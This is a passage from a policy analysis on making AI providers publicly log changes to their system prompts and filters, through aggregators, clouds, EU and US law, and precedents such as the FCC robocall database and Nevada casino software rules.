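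Aggregators have fewer conflicts but carry much less traffic. A company post, *How OpenRouter Model Routing Works*, puts OpenRouter's volume at 100 trillion tokens a month across more than 70 hosts and developers. In October 2025, OpenAI's API alone processed about 6 billion tokens a minute, or roughly 260 trillion a month, and Google reported 1,300 trillion a month across all its products. These counts cover different dates and kinds of use, so they can't be used to calculate market share. But OpenRouter's volume would be a small part of the total even if all of it came from frontier models, and much of it doesn't.

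A cloud could still make a smaller refusal at little cost to itself. It could keep selling the old version of a model and not load a new one until the new version appears in the log. Suppose a cloud pays the imaginary provider $2 billion a year for resold usage and earns $500 million itself. If a week's delay loses 5% of that week's sales, the provider loses about $1.9 million and the cloud about $0.5 million. Four such delays a year would cost the provider about $7.7 million, more than the $5 million a year it would spend on logging.

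The figures are invented, and the provider would lose less if customers bought the new version directly. But the cloud's own loss, about $1.9 million a year, is small enough that the cloud might accept it to satisfy large customers who want a log. The cloud could also explain a delay easily, since clouds often release models later than the models' developers do. The rule would need an exception for urgent security fixes, and it would cover only the configuration delivered to that cloud, not the provider's own chatbot.

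### Where an intermediary's refusal would work

It is most practical for an aggregator to refuse a host when several hosts compete to serve the same open-weight model. Twenty-three hosts offer DeepSeek's models, so an aggregator can drop one host and its customers will hardly notice. The host has few ways to retaliate, and the model's developer loses nothing. But if an aggregator removed OpenAI's models, many of its customers would leave.

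Suppose a host earns $50 million a year, 20% of it through an aggregator, and demotion would take away 80% of that business. With a 90% chance that the aggregator applies its rule, the host's expected loss is

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 × $50 million = $7.2 million

Logging might cost such a host $300,000 a year. The host has few secrets to protect, because it did not write the model and customers usually supply the system prompt. The aggregator might account for 1% of a frontier provider's $20 billion revenue. If it removed the provider's models and nine in ten of those customers then bought directly, the provider would lose $20 million. That loss would justify logging if the provider saw more than a 25% chance of removal. But an aggregator that depends on those models to attract customers is very unlikely to remove them, so the provider can ignore the threat.

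An aggregator could start with a rule for only the most popular model families. In a sample from a single routing service, Li and colleagues found that the top five families received 87.4% of the requests for the 16 they compared. The rule should include older versions, because customers kept using them after newer ones came out.

Hosts could resist by selling directly or through an aggregator with no such rule. They could also log inaccurate entries, so the aggregator would need the right to test the hosts. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI's standard terms, for instance, rule out such testing. OpenRouter already tests the hosts it lists.

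An aggregator has fewer hosts to choose from for closed models, but sometimes more than one. It can reach Claude through Anthropic, Amazon or Google, for example. If Amazon logged its filters and retirement dates and Anthropic did not, the aggregator could send requests to Amazon by default, and customers would still get the model they wanted. That would reward Amazon for logging, with very little downside for the aggregator, but it would put only slight pressure on Anthropic, which gets paid for the model either way.

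## Using existing AI law

No AI law in force in December 2026 requires a provider to keep a public log of its configuration changes. The European Union and California require some related records, and New York will from January 2027. The EU's regulator can also demand a provider's internal files and impose large fines. But these laws mostly concern models, dangerous uses and serious incidents, so a provider can change a chatbot's system prompt without recording the change anywhere a regulator will look.

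### Event logs in the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act treats AI systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or border control as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the records they control for at least six months.

An event log records what a system did, while a configuration log records what its provider changed. If a tool scores job applications, its event log might show that it gave an applicant 62 out of 100 at 10:14 on 3 May. A configuration log would show that the provider had rewritten the tool's prompt at nine that morning. An investigator with only the event log could see that scores fell after nine but could not tell why.

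The text of Article 12 in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* requires the log to capture events that help to identify risks or a "substantial modification". Such logs typically include the model version, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, but a version name can stay the same when the prompt changes. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Article 12 also does not require the log to be public or append-only.

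These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament Research keeps up to date.

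### When a change to a high-risk system counts

The Act's technical documentation is closer to a configuration log. The provider of a high-risk system will have to describe the relevant changes it makes over the system's life and keep the documentation for ten years. Authorities can ask to see it, but the public can't.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements). The Act defines it as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment for each prompt change by describing the changes it expects in advance. That is sensible for routine updates, but it means this category will cover only some changes.

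Article 72 also requires providers to monitor their systems after release and collect data on how well they perform. The data might reveal that a hiring tool had become less accurate, but the article does not require a dated entry for each change that could explain the decline.

The postponement also gives providers a reason to describe every change as minor. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is mostly exempt until its design changes significantly, so admitting to a significant change would subject it to the full rules. A log of every change, whatever its size, would make significant changes harder to hide.

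Many high-risk systems also depend on another company's model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), researchers and a partner bank examined hiring tools built this way. The tool's maker is responsible for complying with the Act, but may not get the technical information it needs from the model's provider. If that provider changed a filter without telling the maker, the maker's documentation would be out of date.

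The Act will require the maker and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs. The European Parliament and Council added fines for breaking this rule, so a maker could reasonably ask for a logging clause in that agreement.

### What model providers must document

Since August 2025, separate rules have applied to providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires them to keep technical documentation of the model up to date and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the model's architecture, size, training data and energy use. Providers of the most capable models must also document their safety testing and, where applicable, how the system's software components fit together. The annex does not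 mention system prompts or safety filters.

The Commission has also issued guidance on when a change to a model is large enough to create new duties. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the guidance's indicative threshold is based on computing power and mainly concerns further training. Rewriting a prompt involves no training, so it can't reach the threshold however much it changes the model's answers.

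### What the code of practice adds

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to update their model documentation when they release new versions and to keep the earlier documentation for ten years. The code encourages them to publish some of the documentation but does not require it.

The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Before releasing one, the company gives the AI Office a report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable, describes how the model should behave, and includes the system prompt. If the company plans a change that would seriously weaken its safety case, it must first reassess the risks and update the report, with a dated list of revisions. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed in relevant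 ways.

The AI Office should therefore have a copy of at least one system prompt for each of these models. But most prompt changes don't affect the large-scale risks that the safety chapter covers, such as help with biological weapons, so the company can make them between reports without telling anyone.

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one that covers system prompts. Meta refused to sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

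Signing does not prove compliance either. Only formal European standards create a legal presumption that a company complies, and European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Under the amended Act, it is also the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A national authority usually supervises chatbots that other companies build on these models.

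The Office can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can order a provider to explain its system and to preserve documents. It can also restrict a system or withdraw it from the market. The table shows the Act's main penalties for the imaginary provider with $20 billion in yearly revenue.

| Breach | Maximum penalty | For the imaginary provider |
|---|---|---|
| Most duties | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million |
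| Misleading answers to the regulator | 1% or €7.5 million, whichever is higher | $200 million |
| Refusing an inspection or ignoring an order | 5% of average daily revenue for each day | About $2.7 million a day |

The Office can order a provider to keep records only if they are needed to check compliance with the Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that can foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the systems have adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council give safe prompt design and content filters as examples of such safeguards. A provider accused of removing a safeguard would need dated records to show that the safeguard was active, and the Office could order the provider to keep those records.

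The amended Act also provides a direct way to make a configuration log binding. A company under investigation can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them compulsory and close the case. The company could commit to logging every change to its chatbot's prompt and filters. Breaking that commitment could cost it up to 3% of its revenue. The Office must publish the main content of its decision, so outsiders would know what the company had promised. But the log would have to help the company comply with an existing duty, and the commitment would bind only that company.

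### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its strictest duties apply to large developers, defined as those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Any covered developer that releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one must publish a report on that model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and, within 30 days of any material change to it, publish the change and their reasons.

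SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The law does not define a substantial modification, so each company sets its own threshold. Because the threshold is public, customers and critics can compare it with what the company does.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and failing to follow its own framework counts as a violation. If a developer promised in its framework to log every change to its safety filters, the state's attorney general could enforce that promise. The developer could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish and explain the change.

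New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law treats a new system prompt as a new model.

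### The three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals for regulating frontier AI that Congress is considering. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they focus on what happens before release.

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It would reach a later prompt change only if the changed service needed a new approval, which seems unlikely for routine edits.
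- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The original version, from July 2026, included ongoing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Such assessments could cover a released model, but they would examine its risks rather than record each change.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. These evaluators would be well placed to notice later changes, if the law told them to look. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

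The White House is moving faster on audits. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Those auditors could also compare deployment records with a configuration log if they were instructed to and had a log to examine.

### One unlogged prompt under each law

The table shows how each law would treat the first section's advertising prompt, which ran for two weeks without a log entry.

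| Law | Record required? | Who would see it, and when? | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | No, because a general chatbot is not high-risk | Nobody | No penalty |
| AI Act, model rules | Probably not, because the documentation describes the model | Nobody | Probably no penalty |
| Code of practice | Only if the prompt is still in use at the next report | The AI Office, possibly months later | Probably no breach |
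| SB 53 | No, unless the company's framework promises one | Depends on the framework | Up to $1 million if it broke such a promise |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Nobody | No penalty |
| Federal proposals | Probably not, even if they passed | Nobody | No penalty |

Hidden advertising can still break consumer law in the EU and the United States. But a consumer agency would first have to discover the instruction, and the missing record makes that harder.

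These laws would require more if the change were dangerous. If the new prompt had told the model to answer questions about making biological weapons, a company that had signed the code's safety chapter would have had to reassess the risks before using the prompt. In California, the change might also have violated the company's own safety framework. If the chatbot screened job applicants, the provider would, from December 2027, have to document relevant prompt changes.

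### Could a regulator replace the browser?

A regulator has several advantages over the other gatekeepers. Its rules cover direct sales, while app stores and clouds lose much of their power when users go directly to the provider. The AI Act applies to companies that offer AI systems in the EU, wherever those companies are based (text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A regulator also earns no commission on the service it might refuse.

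A single national regulator can sometimes get an AI provider to change its product quickly. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. But the authority was objecting to the service as a whole, which anyone could examine, and a missing log entry would be much harder to notice.

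The EU's fines are large enough to make logging worthwhile if the law required it. The imaginary provider spends $5 million a year on its log, and the maximum fine is $600 million, so even a 1% chance of that fine would justify the cost. If the likely fine were a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be above 8%. California's fines are much smaller. The provider would need to expect at least six $1 million fines a year, which is plausible only if each unlogged change counts as a separate violation.

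Speed is a greater problem. If a national authority suspects a breach by a provider that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act, but the Office has up to four months to decide whether it will. By then, the advertising prompt would have been gone for over three months. Regulators also usually start with a complaint, a news report or an employee's warning, whereas a browser checks every certificate before the page loads.

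Regulators also mostly keep what they learn private. The AI Office can read a provider's documentation, but confidentiality rules restrict what it can publish. California makes developers publish more, but in less detail, and lets them remove trade secrets. Neither approach gives users a dated list of configuration changes to compare with the answers they received.

Political support can weaken too. The EU postponed its main high-risk rules by 16 months shortly before they were due to apply. The official reasons were practical, including the missing standards, but the delay shows that legal deadlines may be moved.

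A regulator is therefore better suited to requiring a public log and punishing serious omissions than to finding each missing entry. It could leave the daily checking to software and outside testers. Those testers need legal protection, because several providers' terms could restrict benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour for people who test services in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider.

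### Rules based on what changed

Phrases such as "substantial modification" leave providers a lot of room to decide what counts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing them with three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model gains a dangerous ability or refuses far fewer harmful requests | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
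| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes a prompt, filter, routing rule or tool | Log the change within a fixed period |

Only the component trigger would create a configuration log. It would cover the advertising prompt even if the chatbot's test scores stayed the same. It would also have covered Anthropic's 100-word limit for Claude Code, which a drift trigger could have missed, as Anthropic's own tests did at first.

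Abraham and Bucknall do not set a deadline for reporting. A seven-day limit could have let users learn of the advertising prompt while it was still running. If the limit were 30 days, the provider could have removed the prompt before reporting it, although researchers would still have had a permanent record.

The main objection is that providers could game the thresholds. If a regulator measures drift with a known set of prompts, a provider can keep its answers to those prompts stable while its other answers change. Abraham and Bucknall accept this and suggest changing the tests regularly or letting approved outsiders use secret ones. They expect these measures to reduce gaming but not eliminate it.

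Providers could also split a large change into small ones. If a rule applies when a model's refusal rate falls by more than three percentage points, a provider could lower the rate by eight points in four changes of two points each without triggering it. The regulator can prevent this by comparing each version with the last one reported instead of the previous version. The second change would then bring the total to four points and trigger the rule.

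A component trigger is harder to game in these ways because it doesn't depend on the size of the effect. But a provider could move an instruction from the system prompt to a document that the chatbot looks up before answering, and argue that no component had changed. The rule would therefore have to cover any standing text the provider supplies to the model, wherever it is stored.

The EU could introduce component triggers without a new law. The code of practice is due for review at least every two years, so the next review should come by 2027, and signatories could agree then to log their configuration changes. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems, with a voluntary template that could include a dated list of changes. Meta and other companies that have not signed the code could ignore the agreement, and any provider could decline to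 use the template. But the Commission would have a written format that it could later make compulsory.

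## Making intermediaries refuse by law

A law can enforce a condition on suppliers by forbidding businesses to deal with those that don't meet it. Since September 2021, American phone companies have been allowed to accept calls from another phone company only if it appears in the public Robocall Mitigation Database. Under related restrictions, carmakers, medical-device makers and casinos may not use certain changed software until they have recorded it or a regulator has approved it.

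### How the robocall database works

A phone call often passes through several companies before it reaches the person who answers. Carriers earn money from this traffic, so a large carrier had little reason to turn away a small company that sent it millions of illegal robocalls (automated calls). In 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which led the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to open the Robocall Mitigation Database in April 2021. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) describes how the system works.

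1. Every phone company files its ownership and contact details, the state of its caller ID authentication, and a plan for keeping illegal calls off its network. An officer signs the filing under penalty of perjury.
2. The FCC publishes the filing. The company has to update it within ten business days of any change and confirm it every year.
3. Other phone companies may accept calls directly from the company only while its filing is in the database.
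4. If the FCC removes the filing, they have two business days to stop accepting the company's calls. They must still put through emergency calls to 911.
5. The company can't file again until two FCC bureaus agree.

A phone company that accepts calls from an unlisted company risks being fined or removed from the list. In April 2026 the FCC proposed to fine Voxbeam for carrying traffic from an unlisted foreign company.

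Because the rule applies to every carrier, a phone company removed from the database can't take its calls to a more lenient one. A cloud provider acting alone can't prevent this kind of switching, since its customers can buy the same model from a competitor.

Most of the industry thought the first version of the rule covered every company that handled a call, but TransNexus' *Is there a flaw in the Robocall Mitigation Database rule?* explains that the text seemed to cover only the company where the call began. Under that reading, an unlisted intermediary could have passed calls along. The FCC gradually extended the rule, and since February 2024 every company that carries a call has had to file. A similar law for AI would need to cover hosts and aggregators from the start.

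### Removals and their effect on robocalls

The FCC began with orders against seven phone companies, as described in the Cloud Communications Alliance's *FCC Enforcement Bureau Orders 7 Providers to Show Cause*. In 2022 it removed one of them, Global UC, which had uploaded general technical information instead of a plan.

Large-scale removals came later. In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 companies to complete their filings or explain why they should not be removed. In August 2025 it removed 185 of them, and then another 1,203. The two removal orders account for nearly all of the roughly 1,400 removals since January 2025, and they punished missing information rather than illegal calls. Some later removals were for conduct. On 13 November 2026 the FCC removed eight companies that had repeatedly failed to answer questions about suspected illegal calls (Keith 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers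 for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*).

After the mass removal in August 2025, many of the companies asked to return, and the FCC provisionally let some back in to limit disruption for their customers. The FCC's *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2026) records that 14 of these companies still did not complete their filings, so the FCC removed them again in September 2026. By then it had given them at least five notices over 29 months.

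Any effect on the number of robocalls is hard to find. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* cites estimates by YouMail, a company that sells call protection, of 52.8 billion calls in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025. The yearly total had stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years. Monthly calls fell to just under 3.8 billion in October 2025, 24% below their April peak, but YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) shows the decline began months before the August removals. By July 2026 monthly calls had risen back to 4.35 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. robocall volume reaches one-year high in July* (2026).

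These totals include lawful calls, such as appointment reminders. Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 49% of the July calls. But in October 2025, *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025) reported that spam robocalls alone were at a six-year high. US complaints about unwanted calls rose by about 26% that year, according to *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines* (Gephardt, 2026). Nobody knows how many calls Americans would have received without the database, so it may have prevented a larger rise.

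The rule did get phone companies to file, and the database held more than 11,000 filings in July 2026. This is the more relevant result for a configuration log, but a filing is useful only if its contents are true.

### How phone companies evaded the rule

Some companies filed documents that had nothing to do with robocalls, and the FCC removed 12 of these companies for it in a single order. A different company uploaded a tax document in place of its plan, and another filed a stranger's personal details.

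Others came back under new names. One Owl Telecom had the same staff, internet addresses and customers as two companies already ordered to stop illegal traffic. The FCC also suspects that some people file for spare companies so they can resume calling as soon as they lose a listing. Foreign companies may be renting a server or a shared address in the United States to pass as domestic ones and attract less scrutiny.

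False claims are harder to count. In July 2026, there were 6,689 filings in which a company reported having fully or partly introduced caller ID authentication, but only 2,143 companies were on the official list of those authorised to take part. The difference shows why a regulator should compare filings with a second record, though it doesn't measure how many claims were false, because some companies may share credentials.

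The FCC has proposed keeping new filings out of the database until its staff accept them. It also asked for comment on letting filings expire each year and on requiring a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the company can't. The letter would make it more expensive for a company to return under a new name.

### Three rules for changed software

The robocall rule applies to whole companies. In three other industries, the rules apply to particular versions of software.

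| | Vehicles (UN Regulation 156) | Medical AI (US change control plans) | Casino machines (Nevada) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The maker, then the vehicle approval authority | The regulator reviews the plan; the maker tests each change | The regulator or an independent laboratory; casinos can also check |
| When | Before release, and at later inspections | Before the product's approval, then before each change | Before use, and on the casino floor |
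| Against what | The approved software and its identification number | The changes and tests described in the plan | The hash of the approved program |
| Penalty | The authority can withdraw approval to sell the vehicle type | The changed product is illegal to sell if it needed a new approval | The regulator can fine the casino or take its licence |

*UN Regulation No. 156* applies to cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates. A maker needs an audited system for managing updates before it can sell such a vehicle. The maker must be able to prove which software runs on which type of vehicle and whether an update affects the vehicle's approval, according to itemis' *UNECE R156*. If it does, the maker has to go back to the approval authority before releasing the update.

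Regulated vehicle systems, such as steering, can have an identification number that inspectors read from the vehicle. UL's *Software update management systems according to UNECE R156* explains that inspectors can use this number to look up whether the software is approved. The manufacturer chooses the number, so it is a label, not a hash. The manufacturer also keeps a register of software versions, with data for checking that nobody has altered them. This register resembles a configuration log, but it isn't public.

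The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI get approval for a range of future changes at once by submitting a plan. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely effects, as Vecchione outlines in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. For example, the maker of a program that finds fractures in X-rays could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release a new version only if that version finds at least 95% of the fractures in a test set. The FDA would review this plan along with the original product, and a version that passed the test could go straight to hospitals. A version that also looked for tumours would need a new application.

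Nevada's casino rule is the strictest of the three. Under *Nevada Revised Statutes 463.305*, anyone who operates a gaming machine with a significant modification that the regulator has not approved faces disciplinary action. The casino therefore has its own reason to refuse unapproved software from a manufacturer. It can check the software with the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Hash Verifier*, a small program that hashes a copy of a machine's software and looks up its approval status.

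A casino can hash the software on a gambling machine because it has the machine, but a bank that calls an AI model over the internet has no copy of the model to hash.

### Which businesses could have the duty

A law could apply the robocall rule to clouds by forbidding them to sell any AI service that lacks a valid configuration log. No cloud would then lose customers to a more lenient one. But frontier providers could still sell directly to customers, and a cloud often can't check a service that it only bills for.

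The law could also require app stores to refuse AI apps from providers that don't log their configuration changes. This would affect consumer chatbots, which matter most for hidden advertising, but users could switch to the provider's website.

Banks and hospitals are in a better position because they are the customers, so a duty on them would apply whether they bought a model from a cloud provider, through an aggregator or directly from its developer. Supervisors also already inspect their records. In the EU, for example, banks have had to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers since January 2025. The main weakness is that the duty would not cover consumer chatbots.

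### A model rule for banks and hospitals

Such a rule could read as follows.

1. Duty: a bank or hospital may use an AI service in work that affects customers or patients only if the service is on the regulator's list of services with a valid configuration log.
2. Valid log: the provider adds an entry for each configuration before using it for these customers, or within 24 hours for an urgent security fix. Another company operates the log. Once a year an auditor compares the provider's deployment records with the entries.
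3. Resellers: a host or aggregator logs its own settings and passes on the identifiers of the entries it relies on.
4. Check: every answer carries the identifier of its entry and a logging promise. The customer's software rejects answers without them and confirms within three days that the entry has appeared.
5. Records: the provider promises to give the regulator its deployment records within 14 days of a request. An officer signs this promise under penalty of perjury.
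6. Refusal: if the regulator finds an unlogged configuration, the provider has ten days to log and explain it. If the provider hid the change deliberately, banks and hospitals may not start any new use of the service for 90 days. If it still doesn't log the change, the regulator removes the service from the list, and they have 30 days to stop using it. The regulator can allow longer where stopping would endanger patients.
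7. Liability: a bank or hospital pays a fine if it breaks these rules. It isn't liable for a hidden change if it carried out the required checks.

The fifth part borrows from the robocall database. The FCC removed Belthrough from it in March 2026, partly because the company had ignored an investigation after certifying under penalty of perjury that it would cooperate, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). Proving that a company didn't answer is easier than proving that it knew about illegal calls. An AI provider could likewise lose its listing for withholding its records, even if the regulator couldn't yet prove what they contained.

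### Following one missing entry

Suppose a hospital uses a listed AI service to summarise patients' notes. On 1 March the provider switches to a compressed version of the model to save money and does not log the change.

If the provider forgot to log its new configuration, the configuration has no logging promise, so the hospital's software rejects the first answer. Staff read the full notes until the service works again. The provider notices the failures, adds the entry and restores the service, perhaps within an hour.

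If the provider is hiding the change, it keeps sending the old configuration's identifier and promise. Both are genuine, so the hospital's software accepts the answers.

- 12 March: an outside tester finds that the model's answers have changed and that the log has no matching entry.
- 15 March: after repeating the test, the tester tells the regulator, which asks for the deployment records.
- 29 March: the records arrive and show the switch.
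- 8 April: the provider logs the compressed model, and the regulator bars new uses for 90 days because the provider had hidden the change.

The hospital has used an unlogged model for more than five weeks. It now knows which summaries to recheck, but only because the tester noticed the change and the provider handed over honest records. If the test had missed the compression, the yearly audit would have been the next chance to find it.

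The bar on new uses could still be a strong deterrent. Suppose the imaginary provider with $20 billion in revenue would lose $100 million of new business in those 90 days. A 5% chance of that loss is an expected loss of $5 million, which equals what the provider spends on logging each year. These figures are invented, and the loss would be smaller if customers only postponed their purchases.

Full removal would cost the provider more than a bar on new uses, but the regulator might hesitate to order it. After August 2025, the FCC reinstated some phone companies to protect their customers, and it has never had to cut off a carrier the size of AT&T. Removing a frontier model from every bank and hospital would be closer to cutting off AT&T. A provider has more reason to expect the regulator to order a bar on new uses, because existing work could continue.

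### Objections to the rule

AI providers may change a configuration several times a day, so requiring approval in advance would slow them badly. Nevada's gaming regulator aims to begin testing or inspection within 90 days of an application, according to Vixio's *Nevada Issues New Guidelines For Gaming Technology Approvals*. Few providers could wait that long to correct a system prompt. The model rule avoids this delay because it requires only a record, which deployment software can create in seconds.

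Experiments could follow the model of the medical plans. A provider could describe a test once, for example 40 wordings of a greeting for 1% of users, and its software could log the hash of each wording automatically. But the robocall database's deadline for updates, ten business days, would be too long. The first section's advertising prompt could have been added and removed in those two weeks, before its entry was due.

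**Foreign providers.** The FCC can't easily regulate a phone company abroad, but it can forbid American carriers to accept that company's calls showing a US number unless the company is in the database. A duty on American banks would affect a Chinese or French AI provider in the same way. If the rule applied equally to domestic and foreign services, the provider would gain nothing from a nominal US office.

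**Self-hosted models.** A bank that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers controls the configuration and should have to log it. Casinos are a useful precedent because they also run other companies' software on their own premises. The bank's supervisor could hash the model files during an inspection and compare the result with the log. The precedents are less helpful for people who run models at home, but those people at least control what they are using.

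An AI provider could formally comply with the rule by filing worthless entries, as some phone companies did. Software can reject entries with missing fields, but it can't tell whether a hash came from a relevant file, because the hash of a tax document looks just like the hash of a system prompt. Auditors therefore have to open the files behind the hashes.

The work should be easier than the FCC's, because there are far fewer important AI services than phone companies. The regulator could also refuse to list a service until an auditor has checked its first entries, much as the FCC proposes to do with new filings. Neither measure would stop a provider from keeping false deployment records, so outside tests would still be needed.

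Google sells Claude through its cloud and also competes with Anthropic, so it shouldn't be able to decide that Anthropic's log is invalid. In the robocall system, the FCC decides which companies to remove, and carriers enforce the decision. The model rule works the same way. For most faulty filings, the FCC warns the company and gives it a chance to correct the fault, then issues a formal order that allows another 14 days to respond. For more serious violations, it allows ten days and has proposed reducing this to five.

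Intermediaries might also refuse too many providers. A bank that could be fined for any hidden change might drop every small AI provider. In 2023 the FCC rejected a proposal to punish phone companies whenever they "knew or should have known" that a call was illegal, because it considered the standard unrealistic and likely to disrupt the market. It asked for comments on the idea again in 2026. The model rule protects banks and hospitals that carry out the required checks, so they have less reason to avoid small providers.

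The regulator could also use the list for other purposes. In December 2025 the FCC ordered three Chinese phone companies to explain why keeping them in the robocall database was not contrary to the public interest. It acted because they were on a national security list, not because of their robocall plans. The security concern may be justified, but an AI provider in a political dispute with the government could fear similar treatment. The law should therefore let the regulator remove providers only for logging failures, and let providers appeal to a court.

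The regulator's own staff need supervision too. In the early 1990s Ron Harris, whose job at Nevada's gaming regulator was to find flaws in slot machines, secretly altered machines so that they paid out when somebody inserted coins in a particular pattern. A public log would let outsiders check some of the regulator's decisions, because they could see whether the entries for a listed service were missing or late.

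## Combining partial gatekeepers and phasing in refusal

A frontier provider can usually ignore one buyer, cloud or app store that asks it to log its configuration changes, but thirty may be harder to ignore. Email companies and network operators have introduced similar refusals without any single party in charge.

### How small threats add up

In the compliance model, a provider has a financial reason to log when q × s × R > C. If n gatekeepers of equal size demand the same log, the condition becomes

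n × q × s × R > C

Suppose a provider earns $10 billion a year (R) and logging would cost it $20 million (C). One buyer accounts for 0.1% of its revenue (s), or $10 million, and has a 20% chance (q) of carrying out its threat to leave. The provider's expected loss is $2 million, a tenth of the cost of logging. Thirty such buyers raise the expected loss to $60 million, three times the cost. The provider pays for the log only once, however many buyers ask for it, as long as they all accept the same entries.

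| Situation | Buyers | Chance each leaves | Expected loss | Does logging pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer | 1 | 20% | $2 million | No |
| Break-even point | 10 | 20% | $20 million | Neither way |
| Full group | 30 | 20% | $60 million | Yes |
| Ten buyers defect | 20 | 20% | $40 million | Yes |
| Threats become less credible | 30 | 5% | $15 million | No |
| Ten defect and the rest lose heart | 20 | 8% | $16 million | No |

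The figures are invented, but they show that the group can survive many defections if the remaining threats stay credible. With all thirty buyers, the provider should log if it thinks each one is more than 6.7% likely to leave.

It also matters whether the buyers decide separately. If they do, about six of the thirty will leave on average, and the chance that none leaves is about 0.1%. If they all follow one large bank, there is a 20% chance that they all leave and an 80% chance that none does. The expected loss is $60 million either way, but a provider willing to gamble could ignore buyers who all follow the bank and would probably lose nothing. A group is therefore more convincing if each member has tested its own alternative.

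The provider can also offer buyers discounts to drop their demand for a log. A 2% discount costs it $0.2 million per buyer and removes $2 million of expected loss, so it could satisfy all thirty for $6 million instead of spending $20 million on a log. Each buyer has a reason to accept, because the log would be public and the buyer would benefit from it even if only the others insisted on it. Buyers can resist this by publishing their logging rule as a purchasing policy, which makes a quiet exception embarrassing. A legal duty like the model rule for banks and hospitals is stronger, since a bank could not lawfully take the discount.

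Other gatekeepers can make up a shortfall. The weakened group in the last row, for example, puts $16 million at risk. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that an app store holds back the provider's updates, costing the provider $10 million, and a 50% chance that a cloud company delays unlogged versions, costing it $5 million. These add $5.5 million in expected losses, bringing the total to $21.5 million, just enough to make logging worthwhile. This total is slightly too high if two gatekeepers would cut off the same sales, because the provider can lose those only once.

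### Google's and Yahoo's rules for bulk email

Anyone can put a false sender address on an email. The DMARC standard lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publish a record that tells mail servers what to do with messages that fail an authenticity check. The owner can choose "none" (take no action), "quarantine" (treat them as spam) or "reject", and can ask for reports of failures.

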